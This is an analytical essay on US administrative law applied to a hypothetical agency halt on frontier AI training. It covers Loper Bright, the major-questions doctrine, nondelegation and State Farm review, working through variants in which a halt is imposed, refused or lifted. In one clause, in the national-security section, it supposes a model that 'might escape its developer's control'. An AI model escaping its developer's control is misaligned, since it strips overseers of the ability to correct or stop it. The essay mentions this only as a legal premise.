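The judge would probably decide what "training" means. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts, to improve a model it finished before the halt. The work uses more computation than the threshold allows. The agency calls this training, but the developer says the law covers only creating a new model.

Under Chevron the agency would probably have won, because both readings are reasonable. Now it would win only if the judge thought its reading was the better one. It would still have a good chance, since engineers ordinarily describe reinforcement learning as a form of training. If the developer instead disputed how much computation it had used, it would be challenging a finding of fact, and the judge would normally accept the agency's figure if the evidence reasonably supported it.

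The law in the worked example uses a compute threshold instead of the phrase "frontier model". If Congress had used that phrase without defining it, the agency would have had to choose a cutoff, and a developer just above the cutoff could have sued. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this problem to a dispute over electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor above one horsepower was not small. A federal court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition under Chevron. Today, a court would choose whichever definition was more faithful to the statute, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the definition to the department.

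Congress could avoid that contest by telling the agency to define "frontier model". A developer challenging the definition would then have to show that it exceeded what Congress had authorized or that the agency had no good reason for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, gave the Commerce Department a similar instruction for models that developers had to report. But Congress's instruction could be too narrow. As the Institute for Law & AI's paper points out, an agency with power to update a compute threshold might not have power to consider other factors in response to a technical breakthrough.

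The phrase "adequate safeguards" matters most for a decision on resuming training, and the agency has a good argument that Congress left it to decide which safeguards are adequate. "Adequate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the halt lasts until the agency "finds" that the safeguards exist. One of the statutes the Supreme Court cited as conferring discretion has similar wording, requiring EPA to regulate power plants if it "finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary".

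In variant A, the agency refuses permission because two of five evaluations are inconclusive. If the judge thinks "adequate" has a single best meaning, the judge could read it to mean that no test has revealed a danger. The developer would then win, because the agency has not cited any test that did. The judge could also read it to mean that a developer must prove its safeguards work, and the agency would then win. If the judge instead concludes that Congress left the standard to the agency, the agency may insist on five clear results or accept three, and the developer has to challenge the agency's reasons.

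Even then, the judge would set the outer limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider cost before deciding that rules for power plants were "appropriate and necessary". A judge in an AI case might have to decide whether "safeguards" means only protections built into the model or also includes security at the data center, and whether the agency can refuse one developer because another's safeguards are weak.

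If Congress had added "as the agency determines" after "adequate safeguards", the delegation would be express, and the developer would have little hope of persuading a judge to set the standard. The developer could argue that "determines" covers only factual findings, such as the results of the five evaluations, but that argument looks weak because no test can by itself establish how much safety is enough. The added words would probably not let the agency decide what counts as "training", since they follow a different phrase. The agency would still have to give adequate reasons.

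### How much the ruling changed

Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had given itself "exclusive power over every open issue" about the meaning of regulatory law. Many commentators agreed and called the ruling a judicial power grab.

Merrill (2024) qualifies that charge in *The Demise of Deference*. He finds little conclusive evidence that Chevron made courts accept many more agency readings. He also thinks judges who are modest about their grasp of complex statutes could use Loper Bright to leave agencies considerable authority. He expects the result to depend more on the judges' attitude than on the details of the legal test, and sees little modesty in the present Supreme Court majority. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, goes further in The New Digest's *Chevron By Any Other Name*, arguing that courts can relabel "many, most or even all" of the old Chevron cases as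 delegation cases.

Much of this disagreement is about how plainly Congress has to delegate. Sohoni (2025), in *Chevron’s Legacy*, observes that none of the statutes the Court gave as examples uses "magic words". According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *New Paper Argues for “Gray Doctrine” of Implicit Delegation* (2025), Harvard's Matthew Stephenson argues that courts can still find some implicit delegations, using *Gray v. Powell* and similar cases as a guide. The foundation, a conservative advocacy group, objects in *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* that this would bring back the reasoning the Court had just rejected. The foundation would allow deference only where Congress has expressly conferred discretion or limited judicial review.

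The foundation considers "adequate safeguards" a close case unless Congress adds something like "as the agency determines". But the Court's own examples of language that gives agencies flexibility favor the agency, because "appropriate" and "reasonable" are no more explicit than "adequate".

Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, suggest that the type of review should depend on the clause that gives the agency its power. They would have courts ask only whether the agency reasoned properly when Congress has authorized rules on a specific matter, but interpret the statute independently when the agency relies on a general power to make rules. Their proposal concerns rules, but its logic also fits the refusal in variant A. Courts would review the agency's finding on "adequate safeguards" more leniently, because the law specifically assigns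 that finding to the agency, but would probably interpret "training" independently.

Desai (2025), in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, regards the ruling as mainly an "expressive act", a declaration that courts have the final word on law. As evidence, Desai notes that the majority identified no case that courts had decided wrongly under Chevron. This evidence is fairly weak, because the justices had agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron.

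Desai's argument about mixed questions of law and fact is more convincing. In a negligence trial, the judge sets the legal bounds and the jury decides whether the defendant acted reasonably. Deciding whether three clear evaluations and two inconclusive ones amount to "adequate safeguards" is a similar judgment. Kagan raised the possibility that courts could still defer on such questions, but she doubted that the majority intended this. The majority did not reply.

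Desai cites a 2024 D.C. Circuit case between Pacific Gas & Electric and the federal energy regulator. The court rejected the regulator's reading of a statute but sent the question back because the answer might depend on facts within the regulator's expertise. An AI developer that won in this way would still have to wait for permission to train.

### What courts have done since 2024

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined the first six months of decisions that cited the ruling. The sample included 111 decisions from the federal courts of appeals and 121 from district courts that discussed the ruling in some depth. In direct challenges to new rules, courts ruled against the agency in 31 of 37 decisions, or almost 84 percent. Agencies did much better defending orders such as licenses, permits and enforcement actions. Courts fully upheld 54 of 76 orders, or 71 percent.

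The 84 percent is not a reliable estimate of a developer's chance of defeating a general halt. Several courts sometimes reviewed the same rule, so the 37 decisions concern fewer than 37 rules. The 31 defeats include stays and preliminary injunctions, which courts issue before finally deciding a case. Craig also thinks courts would probably have rejected many of the rules even without Loper Bright.

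The gap between rules and orders may be more informative. Craig suggests that most orders apply a statute in routine ways, while new rules more often extend a statute to something the agency has not regulated before. If so, the refusal in variant A is more likely to be upheld than variant C's general halt under an old statute.

A later study, *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), covers 91 lower-court cases from the 14 months after the ruling. It found that courts accepted the agency's reading in 57 percent of them. Earlier studies had put the figure above 70 percent under Chevron. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, published the study. The table shows how much the results varied with the court's approach.

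| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under Chevron settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

These figures suggest that the AI agency should work hard to persuade a judge that "adequate safeguards" gives it discretion. But they probably overstate how much that would help, because judges may be more willing to find discretion when they already agree with the agency and to call the statute clear when they don't. Skidmore respect made little visible difference. Judges considered Skidmore factors in 15 of the 49 cases in which the court chose the best reading, and agencies won eight of those 15.

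The Americans for Prosperity Foundation responded in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that *Loper Bright* was supposed to lower agencies' success rate. But Lindsay Clayton of the Justice Department called agencies' success rates "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. In *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, Lucero (2026) reports a similar assessment of the appellate courts. The Justice Department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in describing the ruling's effects as mild.

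Success rates are also an imperfect measure, because agencies and challengers may change which cases they fight when the law changes. *Deference Realities* (2026) tries to account for such problems and finds no consistent association between the deference rule in force and agencies' success in court. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Sohoni quotes, guessed that a rise of 3 or 4 percent in agency defeats would be surprisingly small and one of 30 or 40 percent shockingly large. Goodwin and Holm's count implies that the rate of agency defeats is about 20 percentage points higher than in one well-known study of Chevron cases, in which agencies won 77 percent of the time. That would be a substantial effect if Loper Bright caused the whole rise, but nobody has shown that it did.

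### Whether the ruling makes AI harder to regulate

In her dissent, Kagan warned that courts would now play a commanding role in matters including the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." The Institute for Law & AI's paper calls that warning somewhat overstated, because Congress can still authorize an agency to define particular terms. On this view, the ruling matters little for a halt law that expressly assigns each important judgment to an agency.

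Congress may find it hard to write such a law for a technology that changes quickly. An early version of a California bill, SB 1047, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance, so a regulator would have to keep updating the number of operations that meets that standard. If Congress copied the language without authorizing those updates, developers could challenge each one. The paper suggests that agencies may regulate more cautiously to avoid such suits. Congress could grant broader authority, but a very broad grant raises constitutional objections and may be challenged under the major-questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for powers of vast significance.

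The ruling may have more effect where agencies apply older laws to AI. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a newsletter post from July 2024, supports the decision but predicts that it will make this harder. The post also warns that officials could turn to informal requests, which are much harder to challenge, and gives the hypothetical example of the Commerce Department asking a company to delay a model. The White House's June 2026 request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 was much like this example, though no public evidence links it to Loper Bright.

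Loper Bright could also hinder an administration that wants AI development to resume. Merrill recounts that Chevron was long seen as a conservative doctrine that helped the Reagan and Bush administrations deregulate. Under Chevron, an agency could have lifted a halt by reading "adequate safeguards" loosely, as long as its interpretation was reasonable. Now, if someone with standing sues and the judge finds that the phrase has a fixed meaning, the agency will have to show that its reading is the best one.

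## Whether a halt needs clear authorization from Congress

Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. A plausible reading of a vague statute is not enough. The doctrine poses the greatest risk to the agency in variant C of the worked example, where the agency imposes a halt under an older, general statute that does not mention AI. If a developer wins on this ground, the agency cannot save the halt by explaining its reasons better.

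### Two versions of the doctrine

*The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, explains that lawyers originally understood the doctrine as a limit on judicial deference. They now more often describe it as a clear-statement rule or a presumption against agency authority.

*King v. Burwell* (2015) shows the limit on deference to agencies. The Affordable Care Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State", and the Internal Revenue Service read this to include the federal exchange. The Supreme Court thought the question too important to leave to the agency, so it interpreted the statute itself. It reached the same answer as the agency, so the government won.

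Under a clear-statement rule, an agency can lose even when a court would normally have accepted its reading of the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court (2022) required "clear congressional authorization" for a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that the Court had not used the term "major questions doctrine" before.

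The clear-statement rule is a greater threat to a halt than the older version of the major questions doctrine, which has little use now that Loper Bright has ended Chevron deference. A court might still apply the older version against an agency that claims Congress implicitly left a very large question to its discretion.

### What triggers the doctrine

The pandemic ban on evictions is the closest precedent for a halt under an old statute. In March 2020 Congress stopped many evictions for 120 days. After that ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a broader one under a 1944 statute that allows regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the agency then kept renewing it. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court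 voted six to three to allow evictions to resume.

The Court relied partly on the size of the ban. It covered at least 80 percent of the country, and the Court used the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rent relief as a rough measure of its economic effect. No earlier regulation under the statute had come close to the ban in scope. The Court also noted that the statute goes on to list measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, which have little to do with housing policy.

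In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a tariff case, the Supreme Court divided over how to apply the doctrine, but Justice Kavanaugh's dissent usefully lists the warning signs in earlier cases. One is that an agency has found a new power in an old statute. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked a workplace regulator's vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The regulator had relied on its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" and had adopted nothing similar in half a century.

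Courts also consider the agency's earlier view of its own power. The Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly said that it had no authority over tobacco before it tried to regulate cigarettes, and it lost in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). A third sign is a mismatch between the action and the agency's expertise, such as a public health agency regulating landlords.

The last sign on Kavanaugh's list is indirect or obscure wording. In *West Virginia*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act that gave it the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction". In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules in an emergency did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of debt.

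Kavanaugh also notes that the Court has been more skeptical where Congress repeatedly declined to grant the power. Justice Gorsuch accepts the four signs but adds that they are not a complete checklist and that an agency can lose even within its field of expertise.

Courts have upheld some very large actions. On the day it blocked the workplace mandate, the Court upheld a separate vaccine mandate covering millions of healthcare workers, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). The statute did not mention vaccines, but the health department regularly set safety conditions for the hospitals and other facilities it funded.

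### How the justices divided over the tariffs

*Learning Resources* concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat in a declared emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The government collected more than $200 billion before the Court ruled, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Six justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but only three relied on the major-questions doctrine.

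| Justices | View of the doctrine | Were the tariffs lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Extraordinary powers need clear authorization, for reasons of constitutional structure and common sense | No |
| Gorsuch | A clear-statement rule that protects Congress's exclusive power to make laws | No |
| Barrett | Part of ordinary interpretation, since a reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself | No |
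| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation already defeats the tariffs | No |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | A valid clear-statement rule, but IEEPA is clear enough, and the rule does not apply to foreign affairs | Yes |

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had always delegated tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits, such as a maximum rate or a 150-day duration. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs. The government had also stressed the stakes, citing projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

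No majority joined that part of Roberts's opinion, so it does not settle what the major questions doctrine is. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Troutner, 2026) finds that each of the seven opinions interprets the doctrine differently. Ronald Levin, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, suggests the doctrine may now matter less than it seemed to, mainly because Barrett's support for it has become "nominal at best".

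Levin may be right about Barrett, but in a domestic case the doctrine could have a majority without her. The three dissenters endorsed it, and Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of it. With Gorsuch and Roberts, they would make five. Lower courts also still use the doctrine. Troutner reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania recently applied it against the government's policy of detaining immigrants without bond hearings. An agency planning a halt would be unwise to read the tariff ruling as a sign that the doctrine is in decline.

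### A halt under an older statute

A general halt in variant C would have most of the warning signs. The agency would be using an old law to stop work that Congress could not have had in mind. No agency has used a general statute to halt AI training across the industry. The economic effect would probably exceed the $50 billion in the eviction case, because the largest technology companies spend more than that on data centers each year.

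The developer could also cite the president's June 2026 order, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. That evidence is weaker than the Food and Drug Administration's statements on tobacco, because declining to create a requirement is not admitting that the law doesn't allow one. The pending bills that would let the government block dangerous models could become better evidence. If Congress repeatedly considers them and passes none, the developer will argue that the agency has taken a power Congress refused to give it.

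Whether the agency has relevant expertise would depend on which agency acted. A consumer-product regulator that halted frontier AI would look much like the CDC regulating landlords, while the Commerce Department would seem a better fit because its staff already test frontier models. The wording of the older statute also matters. A general power to prevent "unreasonable risks" would be vulnerable, but a power to suspend the operation of dangerous computer systems might be clear enough, even if the statute didn't mention "artificial intelligence".

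On the usual facts, the halt would probably fail. Kagan and Sotomayor might vote to uphold it, because they read broad safety language generously in the eviction and vaccine cases, and Jackson might join them. Even with all three, the agency would need two more votes. The agency would have a much better chance if it stopped one training run because of evidence of a specific danger, since an order that narrow might not raise a major question.

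### A halt under a law written for the purpose

The halt law in variants A and B expressly lets the agency stop training above a compute threshold, so the basic power is clear. Congress does not have to use particular words. Gorsuch wrote in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA could have authorized tariffs by referring to "monetary exactions on foreign imports", and a halt law could likewise refer to suspending or prohibiting large training runs.

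New statutes can still leave major powers unclear. The technology industry group NetChoice, in *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"*, objected to a draft privacy bill that gave the Federal Trade Commission rulemaking authority. NetChoice's argument would be weak against a halt that stays within the terms of the law, but it could matter if the agency stretched those terms. If Congress let the agency adjust the compute threshold, and the agency lowered it enough to cover thousands of universities and small firms, the developer could cite *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have extended permit requirements to millions of small sources, including schools and churches.

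A developer might also argue that the power to impose a halt does not include the power to keep it for years. Its lawyers could cite Roberts's objection to tariffs of unlimited duration, or the eviction ban, which the CDC kept renewing after Congress's own ban had lapsed. They could even use an 1857 Alabama case that Gorsuch cited in the tariff ruling. The town of Cahaba, which had the power to license liquor sellers, set the license fee at $1,000. The court held that the fee amounted to a ban, and that the power to license did not include the power to prohibit.

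These comparisons do not help much in variant A. Congress made the halt last until the agency finds "adequate safeguards", and it set no deadline. An agency that refuses to lift the halt after three months, or even three years, is using the power that Congress described. The argument would be stronger if the agency demanded something no developer could provide, such as proof that a model could never cause harm. That would turn a conditional halt into a permanent ban, much as Cahaba did with its fee. Even then, a court could rule against the agency more simply by holding that "adequate" does not mean perfect.

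### Using the doctrine over a decision to lift

In variant B, the public-interest group could argue that letting frontier training resume is at least as momentous as stopping it, and therefore needs clear authorization too. The Supreme Court has applied similar reasoning to an agency that wanted to regulate less. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Federal Communications Commission tried to drop rate-filing requirements under a power to "modify" them, and the Court held that such a fundamental change went beyond modification. In *Nebraska*, the government also wanted to relieve people of an obligation, by forgiving their debts.

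The group would still probably lose this argument, because the halt law expressly allows training to resume once the agency makes the required finding. The group would have a better case if the agency lifted the halt without making that finding. For example, the law might let the agency "modify" the halt for individual research projects, and the agency might use that clause to exempt every developer. *MCI* and *Nebraska* would then both support the group's argument.

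An agency can also use the doctrine to justify ending its own restrictions. When EPA repealed its coal plan in 2019, it concluded that the plan had raised a major question and that Congress had not clearly authorized it. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning, but the Supreme Court reversed in *West Virginia*. In variant C, a new administration could likewise lift the halt by announcing that the older statute never allowed it. Anyone who sued to restore the halt would have to show standing and then argue that the agency has a power it says it lacks.

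This strategy does not work if the statute clearly grants the power. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA also argued that Congress would not have given it power over greenhouse gases without saying so specifically. The Court disagreed because the Clean Air Act's broad definition of "air pollutant" covered greenhouse gases. An agency operating under a law written specifically for a halt could not credibly claim it had no power to keep the halt.

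### Emergencies and national security

An agency that imposes a halt after an AI disaster will argue that emergencies call for a broad reading of its powers. Roberts rejected that argument in *Learning Resources*, as the Court had in *Nebraska*. He noted that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA remain in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The same concern applies to a halt, because officials whose power depends on an emergency have a reason to keep declaring one.

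Whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security is less settled. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply it to foreign affairs, reasoning that Congress usually means to give the president flexibility there. Kavanaugh has said the same of national security. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the president shares constitutional authority with Congress, as with military matters. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, rejected an exception for tariffs but left open whether other foreign-affairs powers are exempt.

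The government could therefore find six justices willing to decide a national-security case without the doctrine: the three who would make an exception, plus Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who object to it generally. It could still lose, as it did over tariffs, if the last three find that the statute's ordinary meaning does not cover the action.

A halt on training inside the United States would be hard to fit within the foreign-affairs exception. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs applied only to imported goods. Gorsuch objected that the exception could leave little of the rule, since climate change and COVID-19 also affect relations with other countries. The same objection could be raised about frontier AI. A halt that carried out an agreement with China would have a better claim to an exception, as would the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models. An agency that stopped training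 only because a model might escape its developer's control would have a weak foreign-affairs argument.

### Whether the doctrine is good for AI policy

Gorsuch gives the best defense of the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources*. He argues that laws passed by Congress need broad support, so they tend to last and people can plan around them. A power that the executive finds in an old statute is also hard to take back, because the president can veto the bill that would remove it. If the executive could order a halt under such a statute, one administration could stop an industry and the next could restart it without Congress voting on either decision.

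Justice Kagan mainly objects that Congress often uses broad language on purpose, and that the Court has used the major questions doctrine to cancel powers Congress did grant. Safety laws, for example, use broad language because nobody can list every future hazard in advance. Justice Barrett accepts a milder version of the doctrine, but doubts that judges have authority to make Congress speak more clearly than ordinary readers would require.

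The doctrine's vagueness makes both concerns worse. *West Virginia v. EPA*, an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, agrees that courts should be wary of novel powers drawn from old statutes but criticizes the ruling for giving lower courts little guidance. *The New Nondelegation*, a Texas Law Review article, describes the doctrine as permanent and says courts will use it often, because gridlock in Congress pushes presidents of both parties to act through agencies.

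The major questions doctrine could obstruct agencies that rely on older statutes to act on AI, but Congress can avoid most of the danger by naming the power it wants to grant. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* therefore overstates the risk to Congress when it calls the doctrine a "shark in the water" that could obstruct any action on AI by Congress or the agencies. Timing is a more serious concern, because if a dangerous model appeared before Congress had passed a halt law, a court might cancel an improvised halt while legislators were still debating. Congress can act quickly in a crisis, as it did when it stopped evictions in March 2020, but it can also decline to renew what it has passed.

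### Whether Congress gave away too much

Even if a statute clearly gives the agency power to order a halt, a developer may claim that Congress had no right to grant it. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. Making the grant clearer does not answer this objection and may strengthen it.

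Courts almost always reject claims that Congress delegated too much power to an agency. Since 1928 the test has been whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the Court's latest ruling, notes that four justices signaled support for a stricter approach in 2019. The Court has not yet adopted that approach.

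The Supreme Court's ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and for the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. The challengers objected that Congress had set no maximum and had told the regulator only to collect a "sufficient" amount. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

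Justice Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum. If you asked a friend to order enough food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, the friend would not have followed your instructions. The statute described in detail whom the fund should help and with which services, and the Court used that description to determine what the money had to be sufficient for.

The opinion helps defend the phrase "adequate safeguards" because it treats "adequate" as part of the meaning of "sufficient". By the same reasoning, the agency could not lift the halt while safeguards were too weak, and it could not demand much more than adequate safeguards. The Court has also upheld a power to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", in a provision that calls for an "adequate margin of safety".

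The halt law in the worked example is vulnerable because it does not say what the safeguards must be adequate for. They might have to prevent only mass deaths, or fraud and job losses as well. The Supreme Court expects more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, and lower courts may develop that requirement further, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. A judge would probably infer a purpose from the rest of the statute, but Congress could remove most of the risk by stating one.

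The law also gives little guidance on when a halt may begin. One of the statutes struck down in 1935 let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum without specifying when or why he should. A developer could argue that a law that merely lets the agency halt training has the same defect. The agency would answer that it may halt training only while safeguards are inadequate, so the test for ending a halt also governs its start. That answer would probably succeed. If a court rejected it, the halt would end, and the agency could not impose another under the same power until Congress rewrote the law.

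Congress could create a separate difficulty by giving the decision to an independent agency, whose leaders the president cannot freely dismiss. Kavanaugh joined the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote that grants of power to such agencies raise substantial constitutional questions. Giving the halt power to an ordinary executive department would avoid that objection but would give the president more control over when training resumes.

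## Whether the agency's reasons are good enough

An agency with clear authority over a halt can still lose in court if it explains a decision badly. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court should settle the agency's legal authority before it examines the agency's reasoning, since good reasons cannot give the agency a power that Congress did not grant. Courts examine the reasoning under arbitrary-and-capricious review, and they tend to be lenient when the agency has dealt openly with the weak points in its case. An agency can even refuse permission to train a model because it does not know whether the model is safe, but only if the halt law makes the developer prove safety and the agency explains what evidence is missing and why that matters.

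### The State Farm standard

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a safety requirement dropped by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts. NHTSA rescinded that order in 1981, under a new president. It was no longer confident that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers were planning to put detachable automatic belts in nearly all new cars.

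The Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA. It held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence; or
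- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

According to Pierce (2026), NHTSA lost because it had ignored an alternative to rescission and had made a factual finding that the record contradicted. The alternative was to require airbags, which drivers could not unbuckle. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered it, and five also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, argued that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again.

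The U.S. Supreme Court rejected carmakers' argument that dropping a rule deserves the lighter review that courts give to a refusal to make one, partly because the statute treated establishing and revoking a safety standard alike. In variant B of the worked example, where the agency lifts the halt, a court would probably apply the ordinary standard too, because the halt law requires a finding of "adequate safeguards" first. Imposing a general halt also requires a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice, and the first moratorium on deepwater drilling failed in 2010 because it lacked one.

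The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) calls *State Farm* a demanding version of a duty that courts have enforced for over a century.

### Reasons given at the time

A court judges an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave at the time. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert it on the same terms as other holders. The SEC based its refusal on earlier court rulings, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support it. The government then offered other grounds, but the Court would not consider them because Congress had given that judgment to the SEC.

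After the managers won, the SEC reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and the Court upheld the decision in 1947.

In variant A, where the agency refuses an application to resume training, the government's lawyers could not defend the refusal by criticizing the developer's security if the agency had not mentioned security on 1 September. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how strictly courts can apply the rule. In 2017 the department ended a program that protected about 700,000 people who had been brought to the country as children from deportation. The only reason it gave was that the program was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons, which the Court refused to consider. The department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. An AI agency could do either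 while a developer's lawsuit was pending.

Courts can uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably make out how the agency reached it. A short letter might therefore be enough if the agency adopted a good staff analysis on the same day.

### Changing position

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) sets the rules for an agency that changes its policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not penalized broadcasters for a single, passing expletive, but then began to treat even one as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if its new factual findings contradict earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

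In *Regents*, the department lost partly because it had ignored such reliance by people in the program, who had enrolled in degrees, started careers and bought homes. It had also failed to consider ending their work permits while still protecting them from deportation.

An AI agency would have to acknowledge and explain a change in its position, such as requiring five clear evaluations in September after requiring three in March, or lifting a halt despite the same results it had earlier called disqualifying. A new administration could choose to accept more risk if the law leaves that choice to the agency, but it could not treat an inconclusive result as a clear one.

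### What separates lenient review from strict review

The Supreme Court decided its most deferential science case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), in the same month as *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and used cautious figures elsewhere in its estimates. The Court wrote that a reviewing court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

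In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the FCC had loosened limits on owning several media outlets in one market, and opponents said this would reduce ownership by women and minorities. The FCC had asked for evidence on that point and received little. The Court unanimously let it make a reasonable prediction from the evidence it had, and held that the APA does not generally require agencies to carry out their own studies.

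*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a Utah basin. The board's environmental report was more than 3,600 pages long, but an appeals court wanted more analysis of the drilling and refining that the line would encourage, although the board had explained that it did not regulate those activities. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and the majority told courts to accept agency choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The law in that case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the ruling offers less protection to an agency that must also find safeguards adequate.

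A year earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court was much stricter in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). EPA had written a single plan for 23 states to reduce ozone pollution that drifts into other states. It set the controls at the point where further spending in those states would achieve little. Commenters warned that this point might move if some states left the plan. Litigation then removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions EPA had planned to address. EPA had added a clause keeping the plan in force for any remaining states, but it never explained why the same controls would still make sense. The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the challengers, writing that EPA's awareness of the problem was "not itself an explanation".

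The agencies that won had addressed the gap in their evidence, and the challengers disagreed with how they did so. NHTSA and EPA lost because they had left an obvious question unanswered. Technical difficulty does not explain the results, since EPA lost even though ozone modeling is also hard for judges to assess. Nor does the direction of the policy, since the FCC and NHTSA were both loosening their rules and only the FCC won.

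This distinction makes outcomes only partly predictable, because judges can disagree about whether a question was obvious. Justice Barrett's dissent in *Ohio* called the majority's theory "underdeveloped" and contended that EPA's method apparently did not depend on how many states took part. The Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* goes too far in accusing the Court of putting its own view above that of agency scientists, because the majority accepted that EPA might have a good answer and faulted it for not giving one. But a judge who dislikes a decision can often find some comment that the agency answered poorly. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* points out that nothing in the APA expressly says agencies must respond to comments at all.

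### Wages and White Lion: a refusal for lack of evidence

The closest precedent for variant A is a dispute over flavored e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who would switch to the product against the people, often teenagers, who would start using nicotine. By a court-ordered deadline in September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied to sell over 6.5 million products.

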